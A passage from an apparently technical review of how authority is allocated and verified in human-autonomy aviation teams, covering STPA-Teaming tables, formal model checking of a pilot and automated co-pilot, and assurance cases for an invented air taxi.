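| 3 | No | No | Yes | No | The co-pilot is steering by a faulty sensor |
| 4 | No | No | Yes | Yes | The co-pilot switches off the accurate sensor |
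| 5 | No | Yes | No | No | Always, as nobody is flying |
| 6 | No | Yes | No | Yes | Always, as nobody is flying |
| 7 | No | Yes | Yes | No | The pilot switches off the accurate sensor |
| 8 | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | They switch off different sensors |
| 9 | Yes | No | No | No | The pilot is following a display that uses a faulty sensor |
| 10 | Yes | No | No | Yes | The pilot's display loses its position reading |
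| 11 | Yes | No | Yes | No | They steer in different directions |
| 12 | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | They steer differently, or the accurate sensor goes off |
| 13 | Yes | Yes | No | No | Using the switch distracts the pilot from flying |
| 14 | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | They switch off different sensors, and the pilot can't see the pad |
| 15 | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | They steer differently, or the accurate sensor goes off |
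| 16 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | They steer differently, or switch off different sensors |

The analyst then writes each unsafe row as a sentence. Row 8 becomes "The co-pilot flies the approach and switches off a position sensor, and the pilot does not fly but switches off a position sensor, when they have chosen different sensors." The hazard is that the aircraft descends towards the pad with its position unknown.

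This table covers giving and withholding actions but not timing, so Kopeikin and colleagues add another for the order in which controllers start and stop. For two controllers and two actions, it has eight rows, because the actions can be assigned one to each controller in two ways, and each controller either starts or stops its action (2 × 2 × 2 = 8).

If we count flying by hand and flying automatically as separate actions, four of the eight rows are possible, because only the pilot can fly by hand and only the co-pilot can fly automatically.

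| The pilot | before the co-pilot | When this could be unsafe |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Starts flying by hand | Starts flying automatically | The pilot hasn't let go of the controls |
| Starts flying by hand | Stops flying automatically | They steer against each other |
| Stops flying by hand | Starts flying automatically | Nobody steers in between |
| Stops flying by hand | Stops flying automatically | The aircraft is still in the air |

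In all these rows, the pilot acts before the co-pilot. The analyst also has to check the reverse order, because a pilot who takes over from the co-pilot can leave the same gap as one who hands over.

### Four kinds of trouble with authority

Kopeikin designed the procedure to reveal gaps, overlaps, transfers and mismatches of authority. Gaps are the easiest to find. In rows 1, 2, 5 and 6 nobody flies, and in rows 1, 3, 9 and 11 nobody switches off a sensor, which is harmless unless a sensor is faulty.

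An overlap is a row where two controllers take the same action. Both fly in rows 11, 12, 15 and 16, and both switch off a sensor in rows 8, 14 and 16, as well as in row 6, which is already unsafe. An overlap can be harmless. For example, if the pilot and co-pilot switch off the same sensor, the second command changes nothing.

The table of starts and stops includes transfers of control. When the pilot hands over the approach to the co-pilot, one row covers the pilot stopping before the co-pilot starts, which leaves a gap when neither is flying it. Another covers the co-pilot starting before the pilot stops, which creates an overlap when both are. A designer has to choose which of these to risk, or make the transfer instantaneous.

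The rows record who acts but not who is responsible for the result, so the analyst has to compare them with the allocation of responsibility to find a mismatch. In row 4 the co-pilot does everything while the pilot remains responsible for the flight. The pilot therefore has to monitor two functions, even though the row may look efficient.

### Keeping the table manageable

N controllers and M actions give 2^(NM) combinations, because each row has N × M yes-or-no entries. The air taxi's three team members and three functions give 2⁹ = 512 combinations. At one minute per row, checking them all would take about eight and a half hours. Five controllers and five actions give 2²⁵, or about 33.6 million, combinations, which would take 64 years to check without a break.

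Kopeikin handles this growth with an algorithm that uses abstraction, which means grouping rows that differ only in details that don't matter yet. The algorithm also automates part of the search. For the air taxi, an analyst could first ask whether nobody, exactly one member or several members give each action. This reduces the 512 rows to 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 groups.

In nine of the 27 grouped rows, nobody flies. These nine stand for 64 of the detailed rows (1 × 8 × 8), all of which are unsafe during an approach because nobody is flying, whatever else the team is doing. The analyst can record one hazard and leave the 64 rows unexpanded. Other groups need more detail. For instance, the analyst has to split up "exactly one member flies" because the pilot can look out of the window but the co-pilot can't.

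Pruning, which means deleting rows that can't happen, reduces the work further. However, an action that the rules forbid may still happen. Only the ground operator may choose the landing pad, and only the pilot and co-pilot may switch off a sensor or fly. Deleting every forbidden action would leave five entries in each row and 2⁵ = 32 rows in the table.

But this would delete the earlier case of the pilot who hasn't heard about a change of pad and steers back to the old one. The pilot has no authority to choose the pad but can do so by hand. It is safer to delete only what the equipment makes impossible, such as the ground operator steering the aircraft. Keeping the pilot's unauthorised choice of pad gives six entries and 2⁶ = 64 rows, still only an eighth of the original table.

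### From one row to a safety requirement

Once analysts have found an unsafe combination, they have to explain how a competent team could produce it. Kopeikin and colleagues give four steps, applied here to row 8, where the pilot and co-pilot switch off different sensors:

1. *Consider how each controller might come to act this way.* The co-pilot switches off sensor A because A disagrees with the position it predicted. The pilot looks at the pad, sees that A is right, and switches off sensor B.
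2. *Look for causes inside each controller.* The co-pilot's prediction doesn't allow for a gust of wind that has just moved the aircraft. The pilot assumes that the co-pilot's warning about A is only a suggestion.
3. *Look for causes in how they work together.* Here the nine dynamics of collaborative control serve as a checklist. Authority over the sensors is shared, the two have different pictures of which sensor is faulty, and the pilot has no way to tell the co-pilot that its diagnosis is wrong.
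4. *Look for other causes.* The pilot's display takes two seconds to show that A is off, so the pilot switches off B believing that A is still connected.

Analysts also have to consider commands that were correct but had no effect. For example, the pilot might notice the mistake and reconnect A, but the sensor could take ten seconds to restart.

These causes combine into one scenario. A gust pushes the air taxi sideways, and the co-pilot wrongly rejects sensor A. The pilot, who can see that A is accurate, switches off B before the display has updated. The aircraft continues its automatic approach with no position reading.

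A faster display would help with step 4 but not with the disagreement. A better requirement might be: "During an approach, both position sensors must stay connected until the pilot and co-pilot select the same one to switch off. If they do not agree within five seconds, the aircraft must break off the landing."

This takes away each agent's power to switch off a sensor alone, so the combinations in rows 4 and 7 would no longer disconnect anything. It also raises new questions, such as what happens if the battery is too low to break off the landing. "Break off the landing" is now an action that either agent can give or withhold, and adding it to the table for both pilot and co-pilot increases the rows from 16 to 2⁶ = 64. The analysis therefore has to be repeated when the design changes, although the earlier results for flying and for the sensors are still a useful start.

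### The test on crewed and uncrewed aircraft

Kopeikin tried STPA-Teaming on a team of crewed and uncrewed aircraft that already had a hazard analysis, and found causal factors that the earlier analysis had missed. Kopeikin then used the same case to show how linking the results to decisions about the system's architecture could guide the design from the beginning.

This is a sensible test because both analyses covered the same system. It shows that the extra steps can reveal something new, but not that the combination table was the reason. Almost any second analysis will find something the first missed, particularly when the analyst has more time or different expertise. The number of new causal factors would also be a poor measure of success, since one long causal chain can be written as two factors or as ten. Knowing which of the new factors made a designer change something would be more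 informative.

### STPA-Coordination and the Norwegian drones

Kip Johnson introduced another extension of STPA, called STPA-Coordination, in *Systems-theoretic safety analyses extended for coordination* (2017). It gives analysts four cases of flawed coordination and nine elements to check, including authority, communication, predictability and common understanding. These elements are separate from the nine dynamics that Kopeikin later used.

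Johnson applied STPA-Coordination to bringing uncrewed aircraft into military and civil flight operations. Compared with an official hazard analysis, the method gave additional insights into dangerous scenarios and how to prevent them. Johnson also adapted it for accident investigation and used it on a 2003 case in which a Patriot missile hit friendly forces in Iraq.

*Engineering Safe Human-Autonomy Teaming in Swarm Drone Simulator Applications* (Stensrud, Valaker and colleagues, 2026) applies STPA-Coordination to a course that certifies operators of Valkyrie, a Norwegian military drone swarm. The five-day course has a day and a half in the classroom, one day in a simulator and two and a half days of flying. Trainees manage up to three drones and alternate between two roles. The mission operator assigns tasks to the drones and watches what they find, while the vehicle operator handles launches,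 landings and batteries.

The analysis drew on two flying sessions on 1 February 2024. Strong gusts interrupted one, and the trainees completed the other in poor visibility under low cloud. The researchers had voice recordings, system messages, observers' notes and the instructors' debriefings.

The most relevant finding is that trainees sometimes couldn't tell whether a colleague's message was an order or a suggestion between equals, especially when they were switching roles. This delayed tasks and left the operators with different expectations. Frequent alerts such as "new detection" also overwhelmed some trainees, who then missed information or responded late. The drones' fallback procedures worked reliably when a radio link failed or a battery ran low, but operators were unsure which sensor the system would prioritise and whether a drone would continue its task.

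Stensrud and colleagues propose an interface that shows each task's status and who has the authority to command it, as well as more training with changing scenarios. These seem like good remedies. If the mission operator says "drone 2 should land" and the vehicle operator takes this as a suggestion, nobody lands the drone. An analyst using STPA-Teaming would record this as a gap, and STPA-Coordination helps explain why two trained people might leave it open.

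The trial is weaker evidence that the method can predict hazards, because the researchers had already observed the lost radio contact, flat batteries and confused intentions that prompted the analysis. They conclude that the resulting design constraints and training directly improved the clarity of authority, but they report no before-and-after measurements. They also call for validation in other fields, including maritime operations and humanitarian robotics.

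### Paired decision loops

*Left shifting analysis of Human-Autonomous Team interactions to analyse risks of autonomy* (Larwood, Sutton and Cockburn, 2025) concentrates on the information that passes between a person and a machine. "Left shifting" means doing work earlier in a project, when changes are cheaper. The paper represents each side as a loop of four activities (observe, orient, decide and act), building on earlier work that paired a human loop with a machine loop. The two loops can run at very different speeds.

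The analysis has five steps:

1. Draw the activities of the person and the machine side by side.
2. Mark each point where something passes from one to the other.
3. Apply a general list of failure modes to each of these exchanges.
4. Rewrite the failures in terms of the particular system.
5. Trace each failure back to its causes and forward to its effects.

When a machine gives a person information, the general list has two parts. One concerns the person's intentions, and asks whether they use the information as the designer meant them to, misuse it, abuse it or ignore it. The other concerns the machine's output:

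| Property | What the analyst asks |
| --- | --- |
| Accuracy | How likely is an acceptable answer? |
| Bias | Do the unacceptable answers follow a pattern? |
| Variability | Does the same input always produce the same answer? |
| Stability | Does a small change in the input greatly change the answer? |
| Uncertainty | Does the system take account of doubtful inputs and report its own confidence? |
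| Robustness | Does performance decline gradually near the limits the system was designed for? |

Larwood and colleagues illustrate the method with an imaginary airport where an AI system recommends changes to the landing sequence. An incident in December 2023 inspired the example. An aircraft had declared a fuel emergency, and a busy air traffic controller missed an opportunity to land it sooner.

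In the imaginary case, another aircraft unexpectedly asks to land. The controller and the AI each work out where to put it in the sequence, and the controller may accept the AI's recommendation or use their own plan. The analysts list three ways this exchange can fail: the recommendation keeps changing, the controller can't understand it, or understanding it takes too long.

They consider both the causes and the effects of the second failure. Its causes might include unusual data at the edge of what the AI was designed for, or a sequence that changes whenever the input changes slightly. The controller might respond by ignoring the AI, and after several such experiences might stop looking at its recommendations. Or the controller might accept a recommendation without understanding it. In both cases the controller has full authority to refuse, so a list of rights would not reveal the problem.

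The list of failure modes adds something that STPA-Teaming's table of combinations leaves out. If a warning in the air taxi alternates between "sensor A may be faulty" and "sensor B may be faulty", the pilot could ignore it or switch off the wrong sensor. The table includes these actions, but an analyst would find the unstable warning more directly from the list.

Larwood and colleagues look at exchanges between one person and one autonomous system, so an analyst would have to extend their method to cover the ground operator's conversation with the pilot. They say the method isn't exhaustive and shouldn't replace established safety and human factors analysis. They demonstrate how to use it on a system they invented, so the example doesn't test whether the method finds the failures that occur in practice.

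### Judgement and independent evidence

Software can produce all 512 rows for the air taxi, but an analyst has to think of the contexts that make a combination unsafe, such as the gust of wind, the slow display and the pilot who can see the pad. Two analysts with the same table could therefore reach different conclusions.

They could also start with different tables. Row 8 treats "switch off a sensor" as one action, so the analyst has to notice that the two agents might choose different sensors. Listing "switch off A" and "switch off B" separately would show this danger in the table, but would increase the 16 rows to 64. Like the allocation table, this one omits "switch a sensor back on", and adding that action for all three team members would turn 512 rows into 4,096. Even a complete table covers only the controllers and actions that the analysts have listed.

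There is also little independent evidence on how well these methods work. The developers of STPA-Teaming and STPA-Coordination made the comparisons with earlier analyses themselves, in theses supervised by Nancy Leveson, one of STPA's main advocates. The Norwegian work is more independent, but it covers one training course and has no comparison with another method. A stronger test would give two groups of analysts the same design and the same number of hours, with one using STPA-Teaming and the other ordinary STPA. It would then check their predictions against the problems that appear in later simulator and flight trials.

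## Verifying an allocation of roles with formal models

The hazard analysis of the air taxi led to a requirement that both position sensors stay connected until the pilot and co-pilot select the same one to switch off. Engineers then have to show that the design meets this requirement, but simulator trials can cover only some of the situations that might arise. Formal verification proves mathematically that a model of a system always has a stated property. A program called a model checker can do this by checking every state the model can reach. If it finds a way to violate the property, it returns the sequence of steps as a counterexample.

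From February 2021 to March 2023, Collins Aerospace, Florida Institute of Technology and Soar Technologies applied this approach to a pilot and an automated co-pilot in a NASA-funded project called AHMIIAS (Assured Human Machine Interface for Increasingly Autonomous Systems). The main account is by Bhattacharyya, Davis and colleagues (2021), in *Assuring Increasingly Autonomous Systems in Human-Machine Teams*. (Siddhartha Bhattacharyya, its first author, is not the Bhattacharyya who studied authority and responsibility in air traffic.)

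### From crew procedures to requirements

The project took its rules for teamwork from crew resource management, which airline crews use. Under these rules, a crew member who passes on information waits for the other to acknowledge it, and the pilot in command listens to the rest of the crew but makes the final decision. A co-pilot that can detect a bad sensor therefore has to tell the pilot about it and get the pilot's decision on whether to use it. The display needs to show a warning and give the pilot a way to answer it.

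The team then wrote two scenarios for short passenger flights into a city and ran them in a flight simulator with a model of the AW609, an aircraft with tilting rotors.

In the first scenario, tall buildings make GPS unreliable. The aircraft also has a lidar, which measures distances with a laser, and an inertial unit, which tracks the aircraft's motion. The co-pilot detects that the GPS readings conflict with those from the other two sensors, works out the position without GPS and warns the pilot, who accepts or rejects the diagnosis.

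In the second scenario, a damaged vehicle is blocking the landing pad. The pilot sees it and calls off the landing. The co-pilot calculates routes to other sites and presents the best one with its reasons, and the pilot accepts it or asks for alternatives. The pilot has final authority in both scenarios, although the machine detects the problem first in the other one.

### Contracts for the pilot and co-pilot

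The researchers modelled the team in the Architecture Analysis and Design Language (AADL), a standard language for describing a system's components and how they connect. The components include the pilot, the co-pilot, the three position sensors and a sensor that detects when the aircraft's weight is on its wheels.

They then used a tool called AGREE to give the components contracts. A contract states assumptions about a component's inputs and guarantees about its behaviour. Loonwerks' project page, *Assume-Guarantee REasoning Environment (AGREE)*, calls the method compositional because it proves properties of one layer of a design from the properties of the parts below. The model checker doesn't need to examine each part's internals, which keeps large models manageable.

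In plain words, two of the guarantees are:

- *Pilot:* If the co-pilot reported a sensor as unreliable one time step ago, the pilot now answers "agree" or "disagree". Otherwise the pilot gives no answer.
- *Co-pilot:* The co-pilot keeps using the current sensor unless the pilot agrees that it is unreliable and there is another reliable sensor to recommend. In that case, the co-pilot changes to the recommended sensor.

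The co-pilot may propose a change, but may carry it out only with the pilot's consent. This is level 5 on Sheridan and Verplank's scale, though the contracts also specify what each side must do and when.

The researchers used AGREE to prove nine properties of the team. One is that the sensor in use doesn't change if the pilot disagrees with the co-pilot's warning. Another is that the aircraft uses an unreliable sensor only if the pilot disagreed, the sensor has just become unreliable, or no reliable sensor was available one step earlier.

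The second property follows from the two guarantees. Suppose GPS is in use and was already unreliable one step ago. The pilot must have answered by now. If the pilot answered "disagree", the first exception applies. If the pilot answered "agree" and another sensor was reliable, the co-pilot must have changed to that sensor, and GPS would no longer be in use. So if the pilot answered "agree", no other sensor was reliable.

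Three more properties state that there is never exactly one reliable sensor. The co-pilot classes a sensor as reliable if its position is close enough to that of at least one other sensor. If GPS is close enough to the lidar, the lidar is also close enough to GPS, so both are classed as reliable.

"Reliable" therefore means "in agreement with another sensor", not "accurate". If the lidar and the inertial unit drifted in the same direction, the co-pilot would class an accurate GPS reading as unreliable, and all nine properties would still hold. The invented air taxi couldn't use this rule because it has only two position sensors. Whenever the two sensors disagreed by more than the threshold, both would count as unreliable and the co-pilot would have nothing to recommend.

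### The pilot as an assumption

The proofs establish that the team has these properties as long as the co-pilot and the pilot both keep to their contracts. Engineers can change the co-pilot's software until it keeps to its contract, but they can't program the pilot. Bhattacharyya and colleagues accept that nobody can place requirements on a person in this sense, and put the word in quotation marks when they apply it to the pilot.

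Suppose the pilot is looking for obstacles on the pad and misses the GPS warning. The co-pilot keeps using GPS, as its contract requires, and the aircraft continues with a bad position reading. The proof doesn't cover this case because it assumes the pilot always answers by the next time step.

The interface can enforce some of the pilot's guarantees. For example, it could grey out the button for calling off a landing outside the landing phase. But it can't make a pilot answer a warning, so the researchers suggest checking the expected behaviour in a simulator with a real operator.

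Engineers can also drop the assumption and see what happens. Davis reports in *A Framework for Assuring Increasingly Autonomous Systems in Human-Machine Teams* that the project later used the AMASE tool to analyse faults such as a delayed response from the pilot. Such an analysis can show which properties still hold when a pilot responds late, but not how often pilots do so.

A more ambitious option is to model how the person thinks or works. According to the *Survey of Human Models for Verification of Human-Machine Systems* (2023), a model of cognition can capture the underlying reasons for human errors, so researchers don't have to insert each error by hand. However, such models are more complex and harder to verify. For models of an operator's tasks, Bolton et al. report that verification time in one widely tested approach grew exponentially with the number of tasks and the maximum number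 of miscommunications, though they also present a way to reduce it significantly. If each extra miscommunication doubled the time, a check that took one minute with none would take about 17 hours with ten (2¹⁰ = 1,024 minutes).

A simple contract for the pilot is therefore a reasonable place to start, provided that engineers still test it. It also makes changes to the allocation easy to examine. Neogi and colleagues say the framework let the team try "what if" changes to roles and catch conflicting assumptions early. For instance, a designer could let the co-pilot treat five seconds of silence as agreement, then rerun the proofs to see which properties fail.

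### Checking the co-pilot's program

The team still had to show that the co-pilot's software satisfied its contract. They wrote the co-pilot in Soar, a cognitive architecture (a general framework for building programs that reason somewhat like people). A Soar program consists of rules with conditions and actions. For example, one of the co-pilot's rules selects the take-off operation if the current task is take-off, the aircraft is in vertical flight and the throttle is below 0.9.

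The researchers built a translator that turns these rules into the language of nuXmv, a model checker. Each rule's conditions become the conditions for a change of state in the nuXmv model. They ran 24 queries on the sensor scenario and 26 on the aborted landing. Some queries needed up to 140 steps. One query confirmed that the co-pilot doesn't change sensors until a sensor is faulty and the pilot agrees.

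This query doesn't exactly match the contract in AGREE, as Bhattacharyya and colleagues acknowledge. It restricts the co-pilot only until the first time a sensor is faulty and the pilot agrees, whereas the contract applies at every step. So a co-pilot that asked permission before its first change of sensor but not before its second could pass the query.

The results also depend on a template of how the aircraft behaves, such as how the throttle affects altitude. Without it, nuXmv returned a counterexample in which the aircraft stayed on the ground at full throttle, which engineers can safely ignore. In another, the sensors went wrong but recovered before the co-pilot had diagnosed the fault. That is harder to dismiss, because a GPS signal could easily fade and return as an aircraft passes between buildings.

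Formal verification and simulation together revealed nine errors:

| Where the error was | Number | What was wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Co-pilot's design | 5 | No rule for the pilot's "agree" or "disagree"; no rule for the pilot's choice after an aborted landing; the order to abort stayed active after the co-pilot had dealt with it; the throttle could exceed its maximum; no check that a replacement sensor was reliable |
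| Translation into nuXmv | 2 | Some variables had the wrong type; the translator included an internal Soar state that it should have left out |
| Co-pilot's requirements | 1 | Misplaced brackets in the rule for recommending a sensor |
| Pilot's expected behaviour | 1 | The pilot chose a landing site one time step too late |

Two of the design errors directly concern the pilot's authority. The requirements gave the pilot the final decision, but the co-pilot's program had no rule for responding to it. When the pilot answered "agree" or "disagree", separate software handled the answer, so the fault might not have been obvious in a simulation.

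The missing check on the replacement sensor shows why both stages are necessary. The AGREE model included this check but the co-pilot program did not, so the team properties held for the model but not necessarily for the program. Bhattacharyya and colleagues found the difference by comparing the two, and they attribute such mismatches partly to developing the model and the program in parallel. They recommend building the program from the verified model and keeping the two consistent.

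One translation error, a wrongly declared variable for the air brake, made nuXmv prove properties that should have failed. Such errors are dangerous because engineers can mistake a false proof for a valid one. They can guard against this by including some properties they know are false and checking that the model checker rejects them.

The nine errors are good evidence that the process finds real mistakes, including mistakes about authority. The project didn't compare the process with ordinary testing, so the errors don't show that it finds more mistakes than testing would. Any competent test would probably have caught the excessive throttle.

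### The co-pilot that learned when to warn

A fixed threshold for sensor warnings may annoy one pilot and worry another. The project therefore added reinforcement learning, in which a program adjusts its choices according to rewards, so that the co-pilot could learn when the pilot wanted an alert about position errors during landing. The pilot's responses determined the rewards, though in training a script supplied these responses instead of a person.

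The researchers ran 50 trials and tracked the preference scores for the co-pilot's two rules. After about 35 trials, the score for giving an alert settled at around 1.70 and the score for not giving one at around −1.60.

Neogi and colleagues had no mathematical test for when to stop training the co-pilot, a decision they call "more an art than a science". Stable scores were a reasonable sign that training could end, but the result depended on the starting values, and a different rule of thumb could have produced a different threshold. Stable scores also show only that the co-pilot's preferences have stopped changing, not that they are safe. A real pilot would be less consistent than a script, and during an easy flight might discourage alerts that would be essential on a difficult one.

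The co-pilot gave fewer false alarms when it could learn separate preferences for different types of error and phases of flight. This could reduce the danger that it learns habits on an easy flight that are wrong for a difficult landing.

Davis reports that the team proved each requirement again for the co-pilot with the learning function. This is possible because a rule such as "never change sensors without the pilot's agreement" can hold whatever threshold the co-pilot learns. But the threshold affects how much authority the pilot has in practice. If the co-pilot learns to warn only about errors above 20 metres, the pilot gets no chance to decide about a 15-metre error. Graydon and colleagues include ways of assuring machine-learning components among the research still needed for human-machine teams.

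### Hazards missing from the model

Like an allocation table, a formal model can't reveal problems with anything it omits. The AHMIIAS team model has one pilot and one co-pilot, so it couldn't reveal what happens when a ground operator assigns a new pad and the pilot doesn't hear about it. The set of properties to be proved can also be incomplete. If none of them covers running out of battery, proving them all doesn't rule that out.

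Sun and Fleming (2022) address this problem with STPA+ in *A new safety-guided design methodology to complement model-based safety analysis*. They developed STPA+ in the NASA-funded work that Fleming led at Iowa State University. Like STPA, it uses a control structure, but engineers use it to create the design before verifying that design. It consists of three methods.

The first turns hazards into limits on when an action may start and stop, as well as on how it proceeds. Suppose an air taxi is 30 seconds from a blocked pad. It has to start climbing within 25 seconds to avoid the obstacle, but another aircraft will be overhead from second 10 to second 18. The timeline then has three windows:

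| Seconds from now | Starting the climb |
| --- | --- |
| 0 to 10 | Safe, but can wait |
| 10 to 18 | Forbidden |
| 18 to 25 | Necessary, if the aircraft hasn't started already |

A rule such as "stay 30 metres from other aircraft" would leave out the deadline, which also limits how the team can share authority. If the pilot has five seconds to approve a climb, the co-pilot must propose it by second 20. If the other aircraft stayed overhead until second 25, the team would have to act in the first ten seconds, because there would be no safe time to start after that.

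The second method records each limit in the model with the assumptions behind it. Sun and Fleming use the example of an aircraft descending at a constant angle. With invented numbers, the battery and crosswind might allow angles from 4 to 12 degrees, the landing site might require at least 6 degrees to keep clear of a neighbouring pad, and the aircraft's load might allow 3 to 10 degrees. Only angles from 6 to 10 degrees satisfy all three limits.

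The landing site's limit assumes normal operations. If an emergency brings a backup pad into use, the aircraft has to descend more steeply. A proof that assumes a descent angle of 6 to 10 degrees would no longer apply, although nothing on the aircraft had failed. If the ground operator opens the backup pad, her decision invalidates an assumption in the co-pilot's model, so the co-pilot needs to know about it.

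The third method is a template for the controller, which can be a person, a machine or a team. The controller decides what is currently safe, chooses a target, and then chooses an action to reach it. For each decision, engineers consider what could go wrong even if no part fails. There may be no safe option, a safe decision may become unsafe when conditions change, the decision may come too late, or a delay may make it wrong by the time it takes effect. The template divides the work into 33 main and 12 supporting sub-decisions, whose details Sun and Fleming leave for later.

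Sun and Fleming overstate their result when they claim that engineers who adapt the template will get a controller that automatically handles all the dangerous scenarios that don't involve a failed part. They exclude errors in the controller's calculations, and someone still has to think of the backup pad before writing down the assumption that it is closed. They illustrate the methods with a car merging into traffic and the descending aircraft, but don't test whether engineers using STPA+ miss fewer hazards than others do. By design, STPA+ doesn't cover failed components, so engineers would also need an existing form of model-based analysis.

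## Stating and supporting authority claims in an assurance case

By this stage, the air taxi's designers might have a table of who may do what, a list of unsafe combinations, some proofs about the co-pilot's software and the results of simulator trials. They then need to connect this evidence to a safety claim. In aviation, many of the assumptions behind such a claim concern the crew, and some are built into the certification rules.

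### What the certification rules assume about the crew

Two of the main US rules are in Part 25 of the federal aviation regulations, which covers transport aeroplanes such as airliners. Section 25.1309 deals with equipment failures. Neogi and colleagues summarise such rules as requiring designers to limit how often equipment enters a state that could lead to the loss of the aircraft, and to alert the crew to these failures so that they can respond. An older version of the section, reproduced by CustomsMobile, explicitly required analysts to consider the crew's warning cues and the corrective action needed.

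Section 25.1302 requires the manufacturer to show that qualified, trained crew members can safely perform all the tasks for which their equipment is intended. Under the current text, in eCFR's *Installed systems and equipment for use by the flightcrew*, the equipment must behave in a "predictable and unambiguous" way and let the crew intervene in a manner that suits the task. As far as practicable, it must also help them manage the errors that designers can reasonably expect in service, except for errors of manual flying skill, malicious or reckless acts, and acts under threat. The FAA's accompanying advice, *Installed Systems and Equipment for Use by the Flightcrew* (2013), aims to minimise errors caused by the design and to help crews detect and manage the rest.

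Section 25.1302 applies to equipment that crew members use from their normal seats on the flight deck. The air taxi's ground operator works in a control room, so the section wouldn't cover her screen or radio link. A small air taxi might come under a different part of the regulations, but Neogi and colleagues say the other parts have similar requirements.

Manufacturers can show that they comply with section 25.1309 by following the SAE standards ARP4754B, on developing aircraft and systems, and ARP4761A, on assessing their safety. ARP4761A requires analysts to record each failure's effect on the crew and the crew's expected response. A separate human factors team does the analysis behind these entries. Neogi and colleagues point out that the rules and standards implicitly treat the aircraft as a tool of pilots who are responsible for its safe operation.

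A more specific assumption is that automation can safely disconnect and return control to the pilot. Safety assessments of many existing systems, such as autopilots, make this assumption, according to *Considerations in Assuring Safety of Increasingly Autonomous Systems* (Alves, Bhatt and colleagues, 2018), a report that Honeywell and the research institute SRI International produced for NASA. The report considers replacing one of an airliner's two pilots with an autonomous system.

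The loss of Air France flight 447 in 2009 is a strong counterexample. Ice crystals blocked the tubes that measure airspeed, and the autopilot disconnected. The recommended response was to hold pitch and thrust constant, but the pilot flying misread the situation and put the aircraft into a stall. It remained stalled until it hit the ocean, killing everyone on board.

Alves and colleagues argue that an autonomous system flying with a single pilot would need a "never give up" capability, since the pilot might be busy fighting a fire. If the system had no airspeed data, for example, it could offer to hold pitch and thrust while the pilot looked for the fault. Nobody could certify this capability as safe in the usual sense. Alves and colleagues would accept weaker evidence for such emergencies, provided the manufacturer can show that the system doesn't enter this mode unnecessarily.

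### What authorities asked for after the 737 MAX accidents

Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed in Indonesia in October 2018 and in Ethiopia in March 2019. Neogi and colleagues report that airworthiness authorities then asked two SAE committees, S-18 (development assurance) and G-10 (human factors), to address human considerations, such as how crews respond to failures, in aircraft development and safety assessment.

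Crews don't always react as designers expect. Manufacturers study this, for instance in simulators, but each follows its own procedures. Neogi and colleagues found no well-established industry document on how to validate the crew responses that designers assume, or what justification to provide. The subcommittee S-18H has begun drafting reports on how human factors specialists and safety engineers should work together, starting with functional hazard assessments. Its European counterpart is a subgroup of the standards body EUROCAE, whose page *WG-63 SG-2* lists a draft report on the same subject with a target publication date of 30 June 2026.

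The aircraft manufacturers' trade association, GAMA, also proposes a method in *Predictive Flightcrew Human Error Analysis* (2024). A team identifies a possible crew error, rates its severity without safeguards, identifies safeguards, and rates the severity again. The team should include expertise in human factors, flying, system design and system safety. In the air taxi, for example, the pilot might miss a sensor warning just before touchdown. This error could be catastrophic if the co-pilot is then allowed to switch off the accurate sensor, but much less serious if both sensors have to stay on.

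GAMA gives a good reason not to rely on trials alone. A rare error may never occur in a trial, and an experimenter who tries to provoke it may put the pilot on guard. Manufacturers may still need trials to confirm that the analysis covers all the potential errors. GAMA also advises them to create or update the analysis when they change the allocation of tasks, which would include many changes of authority.

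Another approach is to scrutinise some assumptions more closely than others. ifairworthy's *Human Factors Consideration in Aircraft and System Functional Hazard Assessments* summarises a certification memorandum that sets criteria for how closely to examine assumptions about crew behaviour, including how the crew recognise a failure, work out what is happening and respond.

The FAA's *System Safety Assessments* (2024) revised section 25.1309, mainly to control failures that can stay hidden until a second one occurs. The revision also responds to a recommendation from US accident investigators that safety assessments of new technology should identify and justify their assumptions, and the FAA gives guidance on this in an accompanying circular. "The pilot will answer within five seconds" is one such assumption, and an assurance case should state it where a reviewer can challenge it.

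### An illustrative argument for the air taxi

The argument below is an illustration and would need far more detail in a real case. It applies to a revised version of the air taxi, in which the pilot is responsible for all four functions.

| Function | Who has authority until the last minute | Who has authority in the last minute before touchdown |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Choose the landing site | Ground operator | Pilot |
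| Fly the approach | Pilot, co-pilot | Pilot, co-pilot |
| Switch off a position sensor | Pilot and co-pilot, if they agree | No one |
| Break off the landing | Pilot, co-pilot | Pilot, co-pilot |

The top-level claim is that, in the operations analysed, missing, conflicting, late or unusable authority won't create an unacceptable risk of an accident. This is deliberately narrower than "the air taxi is safe", because a pilot with clear authority and plenty of time can still make a bad decision. Five claims support it:

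1. Every function has an authorised agent in every mode.
2. Where authority overlaps, a rule settles any conflict.
3. Transfers of authority finish in the time available.
4. The responsible agent has the information, time and means to intervene.
5. Changes during operation stay within what the team analysed.

Alves and colleagues separate two kinds of step in such an argument. An evidential step supports a claim with evidence such as test results, and reviewers judge whether the evidence is strong enough. A reasoning step combines claims and should be deductively valid, meaning the conclusion must be true if the supporting claims are. Here the first four claims cover missing, conflicting, late and unusable authority in turn, and the fifth is meant to keep them true while the aircraft is in service.

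All five claims have to hold at once, so doubts about them add up. If the team is 95 per cent confident in each claim, and the claims are independent, its confidence in all five is only 77 per cent (0.95⁵). The claims may well not be independent, since the same simulator trials could support both the third and the fourth. Even then, the combined confidence is at least 75 per cent, because five doubts of 5 per cent total at most 25 per cent.

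### Every function has an authorised agent in every mode

The table contradicts this claim because it allows nobody to switch off a position sensor in the last minute. The designers would have to reword the claim to allow for functions they have deliberately disabled, and show that disabling them is safe.

They would also have to check abnormal modes. Suppose there are three: the radio link fails, the pilot falls ill, or the co-pilot's computer shuts down. Adding normal operation makes four modes, so four functions in two phases of flight need 4 × 4 × 2 = 32 entries. When the radio link fails, the ground operator still has authority over the landing site but can't use it, so authority should pass to the pilot after a stated delay.

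The earlier safety requirement causes a worse problem when the pilot is ill. It makes the aircraft break off the landing if the pilot and co-pilot don't agree on a faulty sensor within five seconds. An unconscious pilot can't agree, so the co-pilot might abandon one approach after another until the battery ran out. One solution would be to let the ground operator agree in the pilot's place.

The evidence for this claim would be the completed table and a model-checking result showing that no reachable state lacks an authorised agent. The aircraft could also check part of the claim in flight. Alves and colleagues suggest monitoring whether, at every moment, either the pilot or the automation has accepted the job of flying.

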